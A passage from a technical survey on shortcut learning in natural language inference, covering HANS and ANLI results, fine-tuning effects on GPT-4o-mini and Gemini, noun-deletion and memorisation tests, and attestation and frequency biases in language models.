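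Gao and colleagues trained on 1,000 MNLI examples, with *neutral* and *contradiction* merged into one label. The right principle for NLI was to answer *entailment* only when the premise guarantees the hypothesis, not merely because the two share words. The misleading principle was to answer by word overlap.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
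| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Right principle added to every input | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Both statements, combined loss | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right principle added to every input | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both statements, combined loss | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The gains of 8.3 and 5.2 points on non-entailed pairs came with almost no loss on the other tests, and Gao and colleagues did not use HANS to choose their settings. But both statements name the three heuristics that HANS tests, so the method, like a bias model built from overlap features, depends on somebody having already found the shortcut. Writing two short statements is at least much less work than collecting counterexamples. Even with the statements, both models label about half of the non-entailed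 pairs as entailments.

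## Have large language models closed the gap?

Large language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. By November 2026 a prompted model could score 78 per cent on ANLI, where RoBERTa scored 31 per cent after training on SNLI and MNLI. But fine-tuning a language model on SNLI lowers its accuracy on difficult examples from other datasets. Even without fine-tuning, the wording habits of MNLI's annotators still raise current models' scores, and older models often labelled a hypothesis as entailed because it matched facts learned in training.

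Early results suggested that more pre-training would help. In 2020, Hendrycks and others compared pre-trained transformers with older networks on seven language datasets and found that the transformers lost much less accuracy under realistic distribution shifts. Larger transformers were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, but more varied pre-training text seemed to help. On HANS, however, *Generalization in NLI* reported in 2021 that size did help.

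Early prompted models were not clearly better than fine-tuned ones. Lappin cites a 2024 test on sentence pairs from computer science papers, in which a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 score of 77.2, Llama-2 with three examples in its prompt had 51.8, and human experts had 89.3. RoBERTa's score fell by only about 2 points when the model was moved between subfields.

Researchers also disagreed about whether prompting or fine-tuning generalises better. Mosbach and others (2023) gave models 16 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and found that larger models did better out of distribution with fine-tuning. Sixteen examples are far too few to teach a model SNLI's artefacts, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on thousands. Lampinen and others (2025) found that prompting worked better for reversed statements and other rule-based generalisations. Mueller and others (2024)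 tested whether adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples in a prompt makes models more robust, and Stacey and colleagues describe the evidence on that as mixed.

### Fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples

Stacey and colleagues, who tested three encoders on eleven OOD sets, also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (the July 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples each. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original version, prompted with three worked examples. The scores below, which they published in March 2026, are averages of five runs after fine-tuning and a single run before it.

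| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, before (%) | After (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| MNLI matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| ANLI round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
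| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| Easier sets, average | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Harder sets, average | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |

Both models gained accuracy on SNLI and on MNLI, whose annotators worked from similar instructions, and both lost accuracy on all three rounds of ANLI. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred within the first 5,000 examples. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7 per cent on the harder sets with 5,000 examples and 59.6 with 20,000, while its SNLI score rose from 92.2 to 92.8.

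About two thirds of Gemini's 11-point drop comes from two datasets. In COPA-NLI, the task is to decide which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The other dataset consists of entailments that a speaker implies without stating. SNLI has a stricter standard for entailment, so a model that has learned it may label an implied conclusion *neutral*. That part of the drop would reflect a change in labeling convention rather than a loss of ability, although GPT-4o-mini has no such drop.

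A more serious problem with the comparison is that the models reasoned step by step before fine-tuning, following the worked examples in the prompt, but learned during fine-tuning to give only a label. Some of the loss may therefore come from answering without reasoning, which seems likely to hurt performance on COPA-NLI, where the model has to weigh two events against each other. Prompting the original models for only a label would separate the effect of not reasoning from the effect of fine-tuning.

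Fine-tuned language models still beat the encoders on difficult text. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples, averaged 48.4 per cent on the harder sets, more than 11 points below GPT-4o-mini and 17 below Gemini. DeBERTa-large and GPT-4o-mini tied on the easier sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. They acknowledge that the language models' pre-training data may have included some of the test sets, which would inflate the difference.

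### Choosing or replacing the fine-tuning examples

Because customers of closed models can choose the training examples but not the loss, Stacey and colleagues looked for better examples. They kept the total at 10,000, at a cost of about $5 per run for GPT-4o-mini, and replaced up to 500 examples of each label with more useful ones. They tried several sources for the replacements:

- **Uncertain examples.** Run the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unused SNLI examples and take those where its probabilities are most evenly spread over the three labels.
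- **Difficult examples.** Ask the original model to rate each unused example from 1 to 10 for difficulty, and take the highest.
- **Misclassified examples.** Take unused examples that the fine-tuned model gets wrong.
- **Joined hypotheses.** Combine three hypotheses written for the same premise, and label the result by the rules that SLR-NLI applies to spans.
- **Synthetic examples.** Have the original model write new pairs in other domains. One version has one-sentence premises. Another has four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of them.

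The researchers asked the model to label each synthetic pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which all eight answers agreed. One researcher also read 50 examples from most of the sources, rated their difficulty and noted labels that looked wrong.

| Replacements | Harder sets (%) | Easier sets (%) | Difficulty (1–10) | Labels judged wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SNLI) | 59.6 | 79.6 | 3.8 | 4 |
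| Uncertain | 61.1 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 24 |
| Joined hypotheses | 60.8 | 78.9 | – | – |
| Rated difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 | 4.4 | 16 |
| Misclassified | 59.4 | 78.6 | 5.9 | 54 |
| Synthetic, short | 58.8 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Synthetic, long and complex | 60.9 | 82.2 | 4.5 | 12 |

The misclassified examples were the hardest, and more than half of their labels looked wrong. If all 1,500 replacements were like the sample, about 800 of the 10,000 training labels would be wrong. This supports the worry that methods such as Just Train Twice amplify wrong labels. A third of the uncertain examples were also misclassified, but choosing examples by uncertainty avoided more than half of the label errors.

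The gain from uncertain examples is small and comes mostly from one dataset. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs per method, the average gain shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9, though it was then statistically significant. Scores on COPA-NLI rose by 4.4 points, which accounts for about four fifths of the average gain. Scores on ANLI's second round, WANLI and the implied entailments barely changed.

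Synthetic examples helped more. The short ones raised scores on every easier set, by 9 points on SciTail, but they were simpler than SNLI's own examples and lowered the average on the harder sets. The long ones helped on both groups. They raised Gemini's average on the harder sets from 65.9 to 68.7 per cent, although they lowered that of Command R, a third closed model, by a point. Without the check for eight matching labels, GPT-4o-mini lost the whole benefit on the harder sets.

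Matching the domain of the test made no difference. Pairs written for MNLI's own genres raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MNLI's matched half to 87.8 per cent, and short pairs from other domains raised it to 87.9. When the original training data was MNLI, which already covers five genres, adding synthetic examples hardly changed the average on the easier sets. The variety they add therefore probably explains much of their value when the original data is SNLI.

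None of this brings accuracy on difficult text back to its level before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's best average on the harder sets after fine-tuning is 61.1 per cent, compared with 64.8 before, and Gemini's is 68.7, compared with 76.9. Fine-tuning is the better choice for inputs that resemble SNLI, but for unfamiliar and difficult inputs, the original model with a good prompt was better and cheaper to set up.

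### Scores in November 2026

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models, most of them much newer than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and queried the hosted ones in November 2026. The prompts contained no examples. RTE has only two labels, and the ANLI column averages the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI matched (%) | RTE (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
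| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

The RoBERTa row combines results from different models. RoBERTa-base was fine-tuned separately for MNLI and RTE, while the ANLI score comes from Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, which was trained on ANLI's own training data. A DeBERTa-large trained on ANLI reached 68 per cent in an earlier study, so only Qwen, GPT-4o and Grok clearly beat an encoder trained on the same kind of example. The language models' advantage is that the experimenters did not have to train them on such examples.

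Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, has the highest ANLI score but one of the lowest MNLI scores. It probably understands MNLI's examples, because it scored 98.2 per cent on new pairs written in the same style, with labels confirmed by human raters. DeepSeek scored 99.4 per cent on them. The new pairs are easier than MNLI's, but the 25-point difference from the MNLI scores suggests that both models often place the boundary of *neutral* differently from MNLI's annotators, or that some of MNLI's labels are doubtful.

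The highest ANLI score in the table is about 20 points below the rate at which a linguist agreed with ANLI's labels. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models have at most 32 billion parameters, so models available at the end of 2026 could score higher.

Min and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on HANS, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not use. This is well above BERT's score but below the linguists' average of 97 per cent. Fine-tuning seems to undo the progress on HANS too, since Gao and colleagues' LLaMA 3.1 8B classified most of the non-entailed pairs as entailments after training on 1,000 MNLI examples.

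### Removing the nouns

A high score on MNLI is weak evidence of inference if a model can get it without the words a person would need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore deleted whole classes of words from the premise and hypothesis. Without its nouns, the pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a". A reader can guess *contradiction* from "running" and "sitting", but people find many of these reduced pairs difficult or impossible to label.

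To compare models with different starting scores, they measure how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score after the deletion, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8 per cent on MNLI and 72.8 without nouns. Guessing gives 33.3, so it kept $39.5/54.5$, or 72 per cent.

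Damaged text also lowers language models' accuracy by pushing them towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 per cent of MNLI examples once the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this where they can by subtracting each label's average score over the whole test set before picking the highest-scoring label. DeepSeek keeps 49 per cent of its MNLI performance with the correction and 22 per cent without it.

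| Model | Kept without nouns, MNLI (%) | Kept without nouns, ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI when words were deleted. The two OLMo models show that size made little difference, and adding five examples with missing nouns to the prompt also had little effect. The contrast doesn't yet prove that MNLI has more shortcuts, because the answers in the two datasets depend on different words. Deleting numbers, for instance, barely lowered the open models' performance on MNLI but reduced it by about a third on ANLI.

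Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because this is one model tested on 400 examples per task. The evidence that Grok is an exception is even weaker than this suggests. At that sample size, the MNLI figure has a standard error of more than six points. Grok also returns no label scores, so its figures lack the correction that more than doubled DeepSeek's. Mistral Large 3, the other model without the correction, has the next smallest difference between the two datasets. Whether reasoning helps a model rely less on such cues is an open question, and testing a dozen reasoning models on full test sets would do much to answer it.

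### Memorised examples or shortcuts?

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model may have read its test examples. If so, it could recognise an example even with parts of it removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in several ways and found little evidence of it.

When asked to restore a hidden word, Qwen succeeded on 43 to 70 per cent of examples in the sentence-pair tasks, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence rather than recalling it from memory. Its success rate fell to between 23 and 35 per cent when the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the pair, and this rate was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

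OLMo allows a more direct check because its developers publish its training text. A search of that text for matching 13-word sequences found 72 per cent of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21 per cent of MNLI's, as expected given that many of ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia. Finding hypotheses would indicate that the training text included the benchmark itself, but the search found only 1 to 4 per cent of the long ones in either dataset. The models had been trained on more of ANLI's source text, yet they performed much worse on ANLI than on MNLI when the nouns were removed. Within each dataset, they were no more robust on examples whose premise appeared in the training text than on the rest. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, when chance alone would produce about 4.

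If the shortcut explanation is right, deleting nouns should lower a model's score less on examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right than on other examples, unless the deletion also removes the giveaway words. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on these examples than on the rest when nouns were deleted. It fell more on them when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never". Qwen and the smaller OLMo followed the same pattern. The hosted models didn't, and for GPT-4o the difference after deleting nouns was reversed.

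New examples give the cleanest test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose labels all matched the intended one. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues, plus 52 made from successive versions of the same article. The table gives the share of performance that some of the tested models kept on the new pairs.

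| Model | Nouns deleted, MNLI style (%) | Nouns deleted, no cues (%) | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style (%) | Only nouns and verbs, no cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs when the nouns were removed. Seven of the models were also tested with only the nouns and verbs, and all seven then kept less on the MNLI-style pairs. No model can have memorised these pairs, so memorisation can't explain the difference. Grok's results followed the same pattern as the others, which is another reason to doubt that it is an exception.

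The pairs have their own weaknesses. Most had a single annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were longer. The MNLI-style pairs may also exaggerate the effect, because a hypothesis-only model trained on MNLI got 65.5 per cent of them right, compared with 54.3 per cent of MNLI itself. This is roughly what Proebsting and Poliak would predict for hypotheses written by language models.

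On intact text, all eight models scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the pairs without cues, so they can evidently draw simple inferences without them. MNLI can't distinguish a model that always infers from one that uses a cue when it is available and infers when it isn't, because both would get the same score.

The study is evidence, but not proof, that memory of particular test examples is not the main explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they cannot rule out that the hosted models, whose training data are unknown, memorised MNLI. It is also unclear where prompted models learned the cues. They may have trained on copies of MNLI's training set, perhaps rewritten as instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that a search for exact wording would miss those copies. A model trained on them would be closer to a fine-tuned encoder than its "zero-shot" label suggests, and MNLI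 would be partly in distribution for it.

### Accepting a hypothesis because it is true

A language model's world knowledge can cause an error that hypothesis-only artefacts don't explain. The premise "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube", since Google could have built it. A model trained on text about the purchase may still answer *entailment*.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, use the term attestation bias for a model's tendency to answer *entailment* when it judges the hypothesis true, even if the premise doesn't support it. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis mention the same two things but relate them with a different verb or phrase. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the relation in the premise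 with a random one, so that "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", and asked whether the new premise entailed that Bush is a politician from Texas. The correct answer was usually no, although a hand check found that about 10 per cent of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were about twice as likely to answer *entailment* when they had called the hypothesis true.

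They also split the original examples by whether the rule "true means entailed" gives the right answer. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect ranking. RTE-1 is the first of the competition datasets.

| Model | Levy/Holt, rule right | Levy/Holt, rule wrong | RTE-1, rule right | RTE-1, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
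| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 performed close to chance on Levy/Holt examples where the rule fails. PaLM's performance dropped only slightly on RTE-1, which shows that the effect depends on the data as well as the model.

Names seem to trigger the knowledge. When McKenna and colleagues replaced them with other common names of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged, the share of entailments GPT-3.5 found fell from 92.3 to 55.3 per cent. With rare names, it found 66.5 per cent. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge changed little. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" reduced the bias on Levy/Holt, but PaLM and GPT-3.5 then missed more entailments.

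A summary may add a true fact that its source never mentions, and a checker with this bias would approve it. To reduce the bias, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) has the model rewrite the premise with other names, producing several versions that agree with what it has learned, and then combines its answers for them. If a rewritten premise is true and entails its hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so the model's knowledge favours the right label. The method improved two models' accuracy on Levy/Holt and made them less sensitive to the bias.

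Current models can still answer from prior knowledge instead of the evidence they are given. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and five models kept between 64 and 89 per cent of their performance above chance. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a model read the passage, though answering without it isn't an error in itself, because a biomedical question has an answer with or without a passage.

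### Common words and believable conclusions

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, towards *entailment* when the verb in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise. This bias often leads to the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, whispering to somebody entails talking to them, and "talk" is more common than "whisper".

Fine-tuning strengthens this bias. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) trained four models on a set of entailments between verbs and divided the Levy/Holt dataset by whether word frequency points to the correct label. LLaMA-3-8B improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on the examples where it does, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the rest. LLaMA-3-70B gained a point on the first group and lost one on the second. Most of the smaller models' apparent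 improvement in inference came from better use of frequency. Stacey and colleagues' results on SNLI are consistent with this explanation, although they did not test for frequency.

Evidence on how belief affects newer models comes mainly from syllogisms, which are judged by formal validity instead of NLI's everyday standard. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments such as "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. Accuracy on arguments where validity and believability agree differed from accuracy on those where they conflict by under 2 points for the strongest models and by as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones.

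The large differences may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues count conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which puts three quarters of the arguments in that category. From their totals, 64 of the 82 arguments where validity and believability agree are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would therefore score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, a difference of 52 points. The small differences for the strongest models are more informative because those models also answered accurately.

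The 2026 edition of SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, included a competition on the same question. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers average two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones. The first is balanced for plausibility and the second for validity. A habit of answering "invalid" raises the first difference, so this measure doesn't isolate belief either. The organisers then divide a system's accuracy by $1 + \ln(1 + CE)$, where $CE$ is the average, so an accurate system still loses marks if its errors fall mostly in one of these groups.
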